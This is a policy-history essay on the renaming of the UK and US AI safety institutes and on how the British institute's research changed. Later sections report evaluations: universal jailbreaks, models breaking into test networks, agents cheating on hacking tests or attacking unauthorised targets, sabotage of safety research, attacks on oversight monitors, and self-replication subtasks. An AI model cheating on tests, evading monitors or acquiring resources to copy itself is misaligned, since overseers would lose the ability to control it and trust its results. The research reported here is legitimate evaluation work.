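| Foreign models | Test models "wherever they come from" | Test adversaries' models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and backdoors |
| Attitude to regulation | Testing is "not a barrier to market access" | Standards and agreements are voluntary; regulation has held back innovators |
| Role abroad | Share results with allies | Oppose foreign regulation; seek dominance of standards |

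The two governments differ most on loss of control. They agree more on weapons and hacking than the names they chose would suggest, and both told companies that they need not fear the testers. Only the American government also gave its testers the job of resisting regulation in other countries.

### Continuity or a change of priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had fought the staff cuts in February, was relieved. MacKenzie's response for the group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. The group had an interest in saying so, because it wanted the institute to survive and praising the administration for keeping it was a sensible way to encourage that. But the plan supported the group's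 description, since it kept the voluntary agreements, the institute's place in NIST and the tests for dangerous capabilities.

NIST later described the change in similar terms, writing in a note on the TRAINS Taskforce that Lutnick had "re-established" the institute as CAISI. US AISI had brought together this group of agencies to test AI for risks to national security. NIST said the taskforce kept growing under CAISI and included more than ten agencies by May 2026. This is good evidence of continuity, but only for the part of the old institute's work that the new administration supported.

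The trade press was divided. MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped "safety" but took Lutnick to mean that he would not abandon safety concerns. His promise was about national security and did not mention safety by name. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described a pivot "toward national security and deregulation". The description is fair on national security but not on deregulation, because the institute had never had any rules to enforce.

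Carvao made the fullest case that the change was real. He first saw a shift of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". A month later, Carvao (2025) called the renaming "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He described two competing visions of AI governance, one in which governments try to reduce long-term risks and hold developers accountable to the public, and another that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. He thought the United States had moved from the first to the second.

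Carvao is right about the aims. An office that must track international competition and argue against foreign regulation has taken a side in an economic contest, which US AISI, at least officially, had not. But he makes the old institute sound more ambitious than it was. It had no power over developers, and its published tests dealt mostly with what models could do at the time. The long-term, public-minded focus of Carvao's first vision was more evident in the Biden administration's plans than in the institute's testing.

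The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Americans for Responsible Innovation was talking about the testing and Carvao was talking about its purpose. By the time Lutnick spoke, Trump had revoked the order that put discrimination and privacy on the government's AI agenda, and NIST had removed "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers. The institute had therefore lost most of its social agenda before it was renamed. The June change added the international role.

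### The consortium drops "safety" in May 2026

The institute's consortium kept the old name for almost a year after the institute itself was renamed. On 29 May 2026, NIST announced that the AI Safety Institute Consortium was now the NIST AI Consortium and would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American-made AI. The agency invited new members and said the change would help carry out Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, also traced the change to that plan and described it as "continuing the trend away from safety".

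That is a fair description of the goals, but the work itself seems to have changed less. NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that much of the earlier work would continue. One of the six new task groups restarts the old group on chemical and biological security. Others will do work that would also have fit the old name: drafting standards for testing AI systems, looking for gaps in evaluation science, writing templates for documenting models and data, and building tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts.

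The remaining group still has "bias" in its name, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL). It will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Its listed subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.

NIST has been stricter about what members say. The amended agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to one passage written by the agency, which gives the goal as "innovative and secure development and use of AI". Members who want to publish an opinion piece must send NIST the draft for clearance. A member therefore cannot publicly describe this work as being about safety, even if its researchers think it is. Government agencies often limit what partners can say so that nobody can advertise an official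 endorsement, and the passage includes a line denying one.

### "Super intelligence"

The autumn renaming began with Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". At the UN General Assembly in September 2026 he said that it made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". On 29 September he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that made "super intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term. Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

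The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Stanciuc explained that SI means whatever American law already defines as AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute.

This is confusing because researchers have long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The order's definition of "super intelligence" covers even a program that filters spam, so the center's new name doesn't mean that it specialises in smarter-than-human systems.

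The White House justified the change in its fact sheet by arguing that the old term implies the tools merely copy human thinking. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, interpreted it as an attempt by Trump and technology executives to improve the image of an unpopular technology. Both explanations concern how AI sounds to the public rather than how the government tests it.

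Officials adopted the term quickly. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), is marked as modified on 30 September, the day after the order. In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) described a briefing on 13 November, when flights across the United States were grounded. A reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI could be the cause, and Mullin corrected the term: "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Hendrix thought Mullin was almost joking.

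CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) sometime that autumn, apparently with little publicity. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, used the new name and gave the old one as the center's name "until recently". On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the center was seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

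### The mission text, before and after

The center's current mission is on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, in the same order and almost the same words, with "SI" replacing "AI" in nine places. The center still has to focus on "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The text is still in the future tense about seventeen months after Lutnick's announcement, so the center "will serve" as industry's main point of contact.

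The current text differs in two other ways. In 2025 the department told CAISI to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on voluntary and international standards, but the current text says "NIST staff" instead. That could reflect a reorganisation or just a wish for simpler wording. The current text also omits the 2025 statement's closing paragraph, which said the center would continue to operate within NIST and work with other Commerce bureaus, including the one that handles export controls. The omission may mean nothing, since a page on NIST's own website hardly needs to say that the center belongs to NIST, although the center's staff have now begun reporting informally to the White House.

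Loss of control does not appear in the current text of the center's mission, and it did not appear in the 2025 text either. The center now has "super intelligence" in its name, and the danger people most often associate with superintelligence, as researchers use the word, is that nobody would be able to control it.

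## Did Britain coordinate with Washington, imitate it or act for its own reasons?

No published document shows that British ministers or officials consulted the Trump administration about renaming the institute. Kyle's statements and the institute's record suggest that he renamed an existing programme because he thought the new name described it better. He probably also chose the timing, and some of the wording, with Washington in mind. That is an inference from the timing and tone, which several journalists drew within a day but no British official has publicly confirmed.

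### Four explanations

If the two governments coordinated, there should be evidence of contact about the name before 14 February 2025, and their announcements should match in timing or wording. If Britain imitated the United States, there must have been an American example to follow by that date. If Kyle was changing the institute's priorities for British reasons, its teams, funding and research should have changed too. If he was only renaming work already under way, that work should have continued much as before, and he should have defended the new name as a more accurate description of it.

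More than one of these explanations can be true, since a minister can relabel a programme to please an ally. The two institutes were in regular contact and had published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so a record of phone calls between them in January 2025 would be weak evidence of coordination unless the calls were about the name.

Imitation, in a looser sense, can include anticipation. A government may see where a powerful ally is heading and get there first without being asked. Most of the commentators who suspected American influence seem to have had this in mind.

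### What the dates rule out

Kyle announced the British name 109 days before Lutnick announced the American one, so he can't have copied it. The gap also counts against coordination, because governments that agree on a joint step usually take it at about the same time. The choice of names is further evidence against coordination, since they have no new word in common.

It is also hard to see whom Britain would have coordinated with. The American institute's director had just announced her departure, and reports of mass firings at NIST came five days after Kyle's speech. The institute was still operating under its old name. That same week, *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, noted that US AISI had picked Scale AI as its first authorised outside evaluator, and took this as a sign that the institute would survive.

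Members of Congress had already been trying to drop "safety" from the American institute's name, as Axios noted in its report on the British change. A bipartisan bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had passed committee in 2024 and would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Kyle may have known about the bill, but it had not become law, and its proposed name did not include the word "security".

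| Date | Event | Bearing on motive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Kyle tells MPs he will make the "safety institute" an arm's-length body | No sign of a new name, a month after Trump's election |
| January 2025 | Britain publishes its AI growth plan | A domestic reason to talk less about danger |
| January | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI | The American direction becomes visible |
| 3 February | Kyle makes a statement on the cyber security of AI | Security is on his agenda before Paris |
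| 8–9 February | Kyle tells The Times that Trump won't oppose mandatory testing | He is thinking about Washington's reaction |
| 10–11 February | Paris summit; Britain and the United States do not sign | Suggests alignment, though the stated reasons differ |
| 11 February | The science minister says the institute is carrying on as always | No sign of a new name three days before the speech |
| 13 February | Kyle signs an agreement with Anthropic that uses the new name | Latest possible date for the decision |
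| 14 February | Kyle speaks in Munich | |
| Later in February | Newspapers report that ministers have delayed the AI bill | A reported wish to please Washington |
| Early March | NIST removes "AI safety" from its agreement with outside researchers | Washington drops the word after London |
| 3 June | Lutnick renames the American institute | Too late to be a model for Britain |

### When did Kyle decide?

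Ten weeks before Munich, Kyle still spoke of the institute as a safety body. In evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December, transcribed in *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), he praised the institute's "safety work" and said he would write the companies' voluntary commitments into law. He also said he would put the institute at arm's length from ministers, including himself, so that it "will not have games played with it by any Minister of the day".

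Kyle may already have been considering a new name without saying so. But if he was speaking candidly, he made up his mind between 3 December and 13 February. The later date comes from the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which already calls the body the "AI Security Institute". Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dated it the day before the Munich speech.

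Parts of the change were probably planned before the Paris summit. Vance spoke there on 11 February, about two days before the date on the memorandum. A department could draft a press release and change one word in an agreement in that time, but two departments rarely agree within 48 hours on a joint team like the one with the Home Office. The theme of the British minister's speech also predated the summit by about a week. UK Parliament's *The Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), his statement of 3 February on AI's cyber security, argued that Britain could take full advantage of AI only if people trusted it.

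So most of the content was probably ready before Vance spoke. But Kyle could have added the new name late to a package that officials had prepared under the old one.

The best evidence that the decision was made late, or was closely guarded, is the testimony of Patrick Vallance, the science minister and Kyle's deputy on these matters. He appeared before MPs on 11 February, the day of Vance's speech. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025), the Labour MP Jon Pearce asked him whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order had affected the British AI bill or the institute's partnership with its American counterpart. Vallance replied that there was no bill yet, and that the institute "is going ahead exactly as it always has". He said such matters were probably being discussed in Paris that day. When Pearce turned to the senior official beside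 Vallance, the official had nothing to add.

This was the closest anyone in Parliament came to asking about American influence before the renaming, and Vallance did not really answer the part about the partnership. He used the name "AI Safety Institute" throughout the session and gave no sign of knowing that it would change three days later. His comments about the work are consistent with Kyle's statement on the Friday that it "won't change".

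Even firm proof that Kyle had settled on the name before Paris would not rule out American influence. Trump had won the election in November and revoked Biden's AI order in January, so a British minister could already see where US policy was heading without hearing it from Vance.

### Paris

The AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting, took place on 10 and 11 February. Meyer reported that Vance told delegates his subject was AI opportunity and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit. Vance also attacked Europe for "excessive regulation". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the end of the summit, and three days later Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name.

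Meyer thought the new mission "appears to be part" of a strategy of falling into lockstep with Trump, and Transformer said the rebranding should be seen mainly as an attempt "to suck up to Trump". Neither cited a source in either government. MacKenzie was more careful in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie wrote that the renaming "follows" a summit at which Vance had criticised AI safety efforts, but did not say what caused the renaming.

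The refusals to sign are weaker evidence than they look, because the two governments gave nearly opposite reasons. The Americans objected to international governance that might lead to too much regulation. The British government said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with "harder questions" about national security, according to a Press Association report published by the British radio station LBC. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, writes that Britain denied its decision was linked to alignment with the United States.

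Denials of this kind are easy to make. Meyer noted that many people put the American refusal down to the declaration's language about inclusion and digital divides, which the Trump administration disliked, and that Britain's refusal was more of a surprise. Britain's stated objection would have been unconvincing if the government had then done nothing about security, and renaming the institute in the same week made it somewhat more credible. Kyle may have cared more about security than about the declaration's other aims, or he may have needed a respectable reason for having joined the Americans in refusing to sign.

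Kyle's speech in Munich doesn't sound much like Vance. Around the time of the summit, Vance had written on Twitter that the risks of AI were either "overstated" or "difficult to avoid". A few days later, Kyle told an international audience that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that governments had to avoid it "at all costs". That would be an odd thing to say if he was trying to flatter the new administration. The British government wasn't taking an especially hard line on China either. When Pearce pointed out that Australia and Taiwan were restricting the use of DeepSeek, Vallance said Britain would not advise people on which models to use, and he welcomed the company as a source of "disruptive innovation".

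The press release ruled out work on freedom of speech, which the institute had never done, and this detail looks more like an effort to please Washington. Republicans there had been complaining that officials used the dangers of technology as an excuse for censorship, and Lutnick made the same complaint in June. British critics had not been accusing the institute of policing speech.

According to a Politico report that Transformer quotes, the institute also edited its website to give "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts" as a reason for evaluating models. It removed the phrase "public accountability" and references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and harming people's welfare. If the institute had only relabelled its existing work, it would hardly have needed to delete "unequal outcomes". NIST cut similar phrases from its own agreement with researchers about three weeks later,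 so if Britain was imitating Washington, it was following the general attitude there rather than NIST's text. The website may simply have been edited to match Kyle's decision to rule out work on bias, but that doesn't explain why he ruled it out so publicly when the institute had more or less stopped doing it.

The newsletter Transformer argued that the case for the change predated Trump, because grouping catastrophic risk with bias and ethics under the word "safety" had given Republicans a reason to reject all of it. Anyone concerned mainly with weapons and loss of control would therefore have reason to move that work under an uncontested heading. Obernolte gave this view some support in the same week, when he named biological weapons and hacking among the highest-level risks that governments should guard against. On this account, Britain sought to please Washington in order to protect the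 institute's work from American politics. That motive is plausible, but no British official has given it as a reason for the change.

### The delayed AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The planned bill would have made the developers' voluntary agreements to submit models for testing legally binding. In November 2024 Kyle said he would bring it in within a year.

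The weekend before the Paris summit, Kyle was still saying that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory. He told The Times, in an interview quoted by Transformer, that he was confident Trump would not oppose this. So Kyle was considering Trump's reaction to the institute's future in the week before he renamed it. This is the closest thing to direct evidence on the question, but it concerns the institute's powers rather than its name.

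Later in February, however, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer, to try to please the Trump administration, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* said there were three sources and that ministers were afraid of discouraging investment, particularly by American technology companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* said that fear of an American backlash had repeatedly held up the bill. All three articles probably rely on the same few conversations, so they should count as one report.

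Chi Onwurah, the science committee's Labour chair, said the committee had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to criticism of Europe's approach by Vance and Elon Musk. The department told The Guardian that it was "continuing to refine our proposals", which it said would encourage innovation and investment, and that it would hold a public consultation in due course. It neither confirmed nor denied that the bill's absence was connected to Washington.

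Vallance had given a different reason for caution on 11 February. He told the committee that it was "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely bespoke regulation of a global technology, and that Britain was working with both the European Union and the United States to see where rules could match. That view gives a government reason to wait for a new American administration's policy, even if it has no wish to flatter that administration. City AM also reported that ministers had originally expected to introduce the bill before Christmas, so they missed their own date after Trump's election but before he took office.

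The bill then stalled. In April, Vallance signalled that it would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, according to *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* (Hersey, 2025). That would have delayed most of its effect until such systems existed. In July, he told the House of Lords that "it would be very wrong to try to rush this". By November, the government could not confirm the timing of any such bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In mid-2026, Ritchie was still asking for the promised law, and the institute had no power to make a company cooperate.

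If the Labour sources were right, ministers were adjusting AI policy to suit Washington in the same month as the renaming, and on a much more important matter than a name. They probably also considered how the new name would sound there. On 11 February, Vallance had confirmed that the government would put the institute on a statutory footing, but when Kyle and his department announced a "revitalised" institute on 14 February, they did not mention this. They may already have been backing away from the bill, in which case the new name gave them something to announce that needed no legislation and put no obligation on American companies.

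Still, the sources spoke about the bill. None of the reports has anyone saying that ministers changed the name for the same reason.

### Growth and the Anthropic agreement

The government had its own reasons to sound less anxious about AI. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer had launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which hardly mentioned safety, according to Jackson. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes the plan as a vision of Britain becoming an "AI Superpower" by 2030, and calls it "incontrovertible" that the government had committed to a "growth-maximising" approach in both public services and the economy.

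In Munich, Kyle argued that businesses will only use AI if they can trust it, so "security and innovation go hand in hand". The UK government put growth in the headline of its press release, which also announced the agreement with Anthropic.

The agreement, a memorandum between Anthropic and DSIT, was voluntary and not legally binding, and it did not commit the government to buy anything. The two would explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online, and Anthropic hoped the tools would use its model Claude. They would also look at uses of AI in science, the security of the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups, and what ministers could learn about the economy from Anthropic's data on how its models were used. The government's new Sovereign AI unit was responsible for the agreement, and the government said it wanted similar ones with other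 companies.

One clause of the agreement with Anthropic concerned the institute, and it promised only that their existing research on the capabilities and "security risks" of AI systems would continue. Nothing in it suggests that Anthropic asked for the new name or got anything in exchange for it. The same-day announcement does show that Kyle wanted people to see the institute as the part of government that made it safe to do business with AI companies. That is a domestic motive, but the companies whose investment Britain wanted were mostly American, so ministers who hoped to attract them had to care what Washington thought, whatever they felt about Trump.

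Growth also explains why Britain dropped "safety" better than it explains why Britain chose "security". A government interested only in growth could have put "innovation" or "opportunity" in the name, much as Lutnick did in June when he renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Rising capabilities and a new team

Kyle explained the choice of "security" by citing advances in AI. He told his Munich audience and Onwurah that there had been "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He also thought it almost certain that these capabilities would keep improving, and that new risks would come from AI agents that carry out tasks with little human instruction.

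There is no reason to doubt the trend, which has continued since. But it goes back to August 2023, 18 months before Munich and three months before the institute opened. It can explain why the institute should work on security, but not why it needed a new name in February 2025 when it hadn't needed one the previous December.

The new criminal misuse team is better evidence that Kyle had changed the institute's priorities. It fitted the government's plans for a law on child sexual abuse images, and Washington is not known to have asked for it. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) said the announcement broadened the institute's role beyond the more existential risks. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) AI Now saw a different priority, the use of frontier models by the armed forces and security agencies, and noted that big AI companies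 had recently announced plans to supply them.

However, Kyle gave no figures for the team's staff or budget, and reordering priorities normally costs money. The institute's research over the following months is a stronger test, and it shows much more continuity than a real change of direction would have produced.

### What Kyle said about it

Kyle described the change as a new label for existing work. In an interview with the broadcaster ITN, reported by Brooksl ahead of the Munich speech, he said he was rebranding the institute to "be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He said that in his six or seven months as technology secretary he had watched its staff examine what new models could do with chemical, biological and radiological material. He added that companies were voluntarily helping to reduce those dangers before release, and that he wanted people to know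 this. He told Parliament the same thing more formally ten days later.

This is a politician's account of his own decision, so it deserves some suspicion, but it fits what the institute had been doing. It also implies that his department had not been fully honest about the work until then. That is slightly awkward for him, which makes it less likely that he invented the explanation to flatter himself.

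In the same interview he also gave national security as the reason for Britain's refusal to sign the declaration in Paris. He said Britain had accepted most of the declaration and joined all the other agreements at the summit, but the declaration had not dealt with the security problems raised by the most advanced AI. He did not mention Trump or Vance. His speech, the press release, the written statement and the letter to Onwurah do not mention them either, and the only Americans named there are companies.

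Kyle's account, like the capability trend, doesn't explain the timing. By 3 December he had been in office for five months, long enough to learn what the institute did, and he was still content to call its work safety. That work had changed little by 13 February, but Britain now had a growth plan, DeepSeek had come as a surprise, and the United States had a new president, who had revoked his predecessor's policy on AI safety. DeepSeek accounts for the instruction to test models from every country, and the growth plan accounts for the upbeat tone. Neither required Kyle to drop the word "safety", and a wish to stay on good terms with the new administration would explain that better. This explanation is probable rather than proven, and new evidence, such as a frank memoir or a released email, could overturn it.

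No known freedom-of-information release or parliamentary answer records a conversation with American officials about the British institute's new name, and no official involved has published an account of the decision. This is only weak evidence that Britain acted independently, because it could easily have told the Americans about the change in advance, as a courtesy between allies, without leaving a public record.

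The later testimony doesn't help either. In February 2026 a peer asked Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, whether Britain was attaching itself more strongly to the United States. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he calls the United States "a very key ally" and then lists his recent meetings with ministers from India, Australia, France and Norway. Nobody asked him about the name. After both renamings, the two governments agreed in writing to a partnership between the institutes. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* gives them "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", a phrase that echoes both new names, but an agreement made after the renamings is not evidence that the governments planned either one together.

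### Did Washington follow London?

The timing means Washington could have imitated Britain, which showed in February that a government could drop "safety" from its institute's name and keep the testing staff. Transformer predicted that month that other governments would soon follow Britain's example. American supporters of US AISI were also paying attention. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the British change by saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", and his group said much the same about the US institute in June.

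There is no evidence that anyone in the Commerce Department used the British case to argue for renaming the institute instead of closing it, though it may have made that argument a little easier. Lutnick had plenty of domestic reasons for the change. Trump's January order had already set the direction, and Lutnick had talked about standards at his confirmation hearing before Kyle said anything in Munich. The name he chose has more in common with Obernolte's proposed Center for AI Advancement and Reliability than with Kyle's AI Security Institute. He chose "standards" and "innovation", although "security" would have suited most of the tasks he gave the center and had just survived a week of bad press in London.

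## What changed in the British institute's work?

Kyle promised in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change", and for the most part it didn't. UK AISI kept testing for the same kinds of danger, and it published more about loss of control than about any other subject, although the press release announcing the new name hadn't mentioned it. Research on crime was new but small. Work on models' hacking ability grew a lot, but only in 2026, when the models had become much better at hacking.

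### Counting the output

The blog on UK AISI's website lists 25 items from before the renaming and 72 from after it, up to 26 October 2026. An older list of organisational news on the site has four more items from before the renaming, for a total of 29. The 2024 research page has no others.

The table counts each item once, by the main subject of its title and summary. A test, tool or grant that deals with one danger counts under that danger, so "methods" covers only techniques that can be used in any kind of test. The last row contains partnerships, progress reports and items on several subjects, such as the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

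| Main subject | September 2023 to 14 February 2025 | 15 February 2025 to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 18 |
| Evaluation methods and tools | 6 | 12 |
| Cyber | 1 | 9 |
| Social effects | 2 | 8 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 2 |
| Several subjects, or institutional news | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 29 | 72 |

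The first period lasted about 17 months and the second about 20, so the institute roughly doubled its rate of publication. The early numbers are too small for percentages to mean much, but the rise in work on loss of control is too big to be explained by how the items were classified. Four of those 18 items are about agents that cheated in hacking tests or attacked targets they had no permission to attack. If those four were counted as cyber instead, loss of control would still lead by 14 to 13.

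Counting titles gives a short notice about new software the same weight as a study with thousands of participants, and it leaves out whatever the institute keeps secret. This omission probably matters most for chemistry and biology. The institute was testing models in those fields throughout, but its blog has only two items on them since the renaming, both from October 2026.

None of the 101 items is mainly about bias. The career-advice experiment and the work on image generators appeared in a longer post about evaluations in general. Kyle's decision to rule out bias therefore hardly changed what the blog covered.

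### Crime

The new criminal misuse team has published little. In mid-2025 the institute described its work to track and reduce criminal misuse of AI, and in July it took part in an international testing exercise that covered fraud. That December it described its work with government and outside experts to prevent the creation and spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse images. Early in 2026 it published a framework for measuring how far text-based models can help someone carry out three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The framework is probably the most useful of these publications, because the institute can run the same test on each new model to see whether the danger is growing.

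The team may have done much more than this without publishing it. A detailed public account of how a model helps fraudsters would itself help fraudsters, and work with the Home Office on child abuse images is poorly suited to a blog. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI's summary of its main results, also has no section on fraud or abuse images, though it came out ten months after Kyle launched the team.

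### The Trends Report

The Trends Report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. It doesn't name the models or the companies, so readers can't use it to compare products.

The Trends Report's list of subjects is good evidence of continuity. In its first-year review, in November 2024, UK AISI said its tests covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. The Trends Report covers the same five subjects and a sixth, loss of control. Loss of control was one of DSIT's four areas in 2023, so the institute was giving an old subject its own heading again.

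In chemistry and biology, models first beat people with PhDs on the institute's open-ended questions in 2024. By late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, and almost 90% higher on questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The experts got fewer than half of the marks because the questions were hard. The institute also asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable procedure. Staff checked a selection of AI-written procedures in a laboratory. Models in 2025 still failed at longer tasks, such as designing a ring of DNA from start to finish.

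The institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many different harmful requests, for every system it tested. Some companies had made these jailbreaks much harder to find, at least for biology. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. More capable models were not reliably better protected, which suggests that protection depends on how much effort the company puts into it. Expert hours may already be an outdated measure, because in February 2026 the institute described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

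### Hacking tests

The Trends Report's figures on hacking have gone out of date faster than its other figures. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's "apprentice" tasks, which suit someone starting a career in security. By late 2025 the best models completed half of them, and one model had become the first to complete a task that normally requires ten years' experience. The length of the tasks that models could finish was doubling about every eight months. Models still did badly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must carry out many steps in order.

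Four months later, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 73% of the expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a company network, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

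The test network was small and weakly protected, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack a poorly defended company once it had access to the network, not that it could attack a well-defended one. The model also failed on a range that imitates an industrial control system, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part. A later version solved that range too, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By May the institute was reporting that the length of task models could finish was doubling "every few months", and that the pace was still rising.

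The institute then built harder ranges, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, announced that both of these OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6.2 Astra completed twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra only eleven because an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs.

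| Model tested in 2026 | Weakly defended company network | Industrial control range | Hardened network (Zero Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 0 | – |
| Later Mythos version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

These results also have limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were again no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore shows what these models could do for an attacker who already had a foothold and had got round the safeguards, not what they could do for any customer. Still, only eight months earlier the institute had tested a model that sometimes beat a weak network, and now two models always beat a strong one. The National Cyber Security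 Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

All three models in the December tests were OpenAI's. UK AISI said it expected to test other companies' models in future, but that depends on the companies giving it access. In September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

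The dates suggest that the new name did not cause this growth. All nine of the blog's cyber items appeared in 2026, the earliest a year after Kyle's speech. If ministers had redirected the institute towards hacking in February 2025, some of that work should have come out the same year. A better explanation is that models became capable enough to make the results alarming, and the institute kept having to replace tests that had become too easy. Some of the work was also for defenders. The institute wrote with the National Cyber Security Centre about how defenders could use frontier models, and its engineers used such models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform.

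### Loss of control and alignment

In March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, the institute published its approach to finding technical solutions to misuse and loss of control. A full research agenda followed on 6 May. In the Trends Report, which refers readers to that agenda, UK AISI says one of its research priorities is tracking the abilities that might help AI evade human control.

Much of the new work is about what researchers call control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. The institute released a software library for running control experiments and tested systems that watch coding agents for sabotage. By July 2026 it was also attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, to find out how they fail. The institute also studied the models' own behaviour. It reported in November 2025 on tests of three Claude models for misalignment,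 including one tested before its release, and in April 2026 on whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research.

The best-known measurement is of self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself onto other computers. The institute broke this down into smaller tasks, such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computing power, but weaker at copying themselves and keeping the copies running. The tasks were simplified, so a high score doesn't mean a model could do the same on the real internet.

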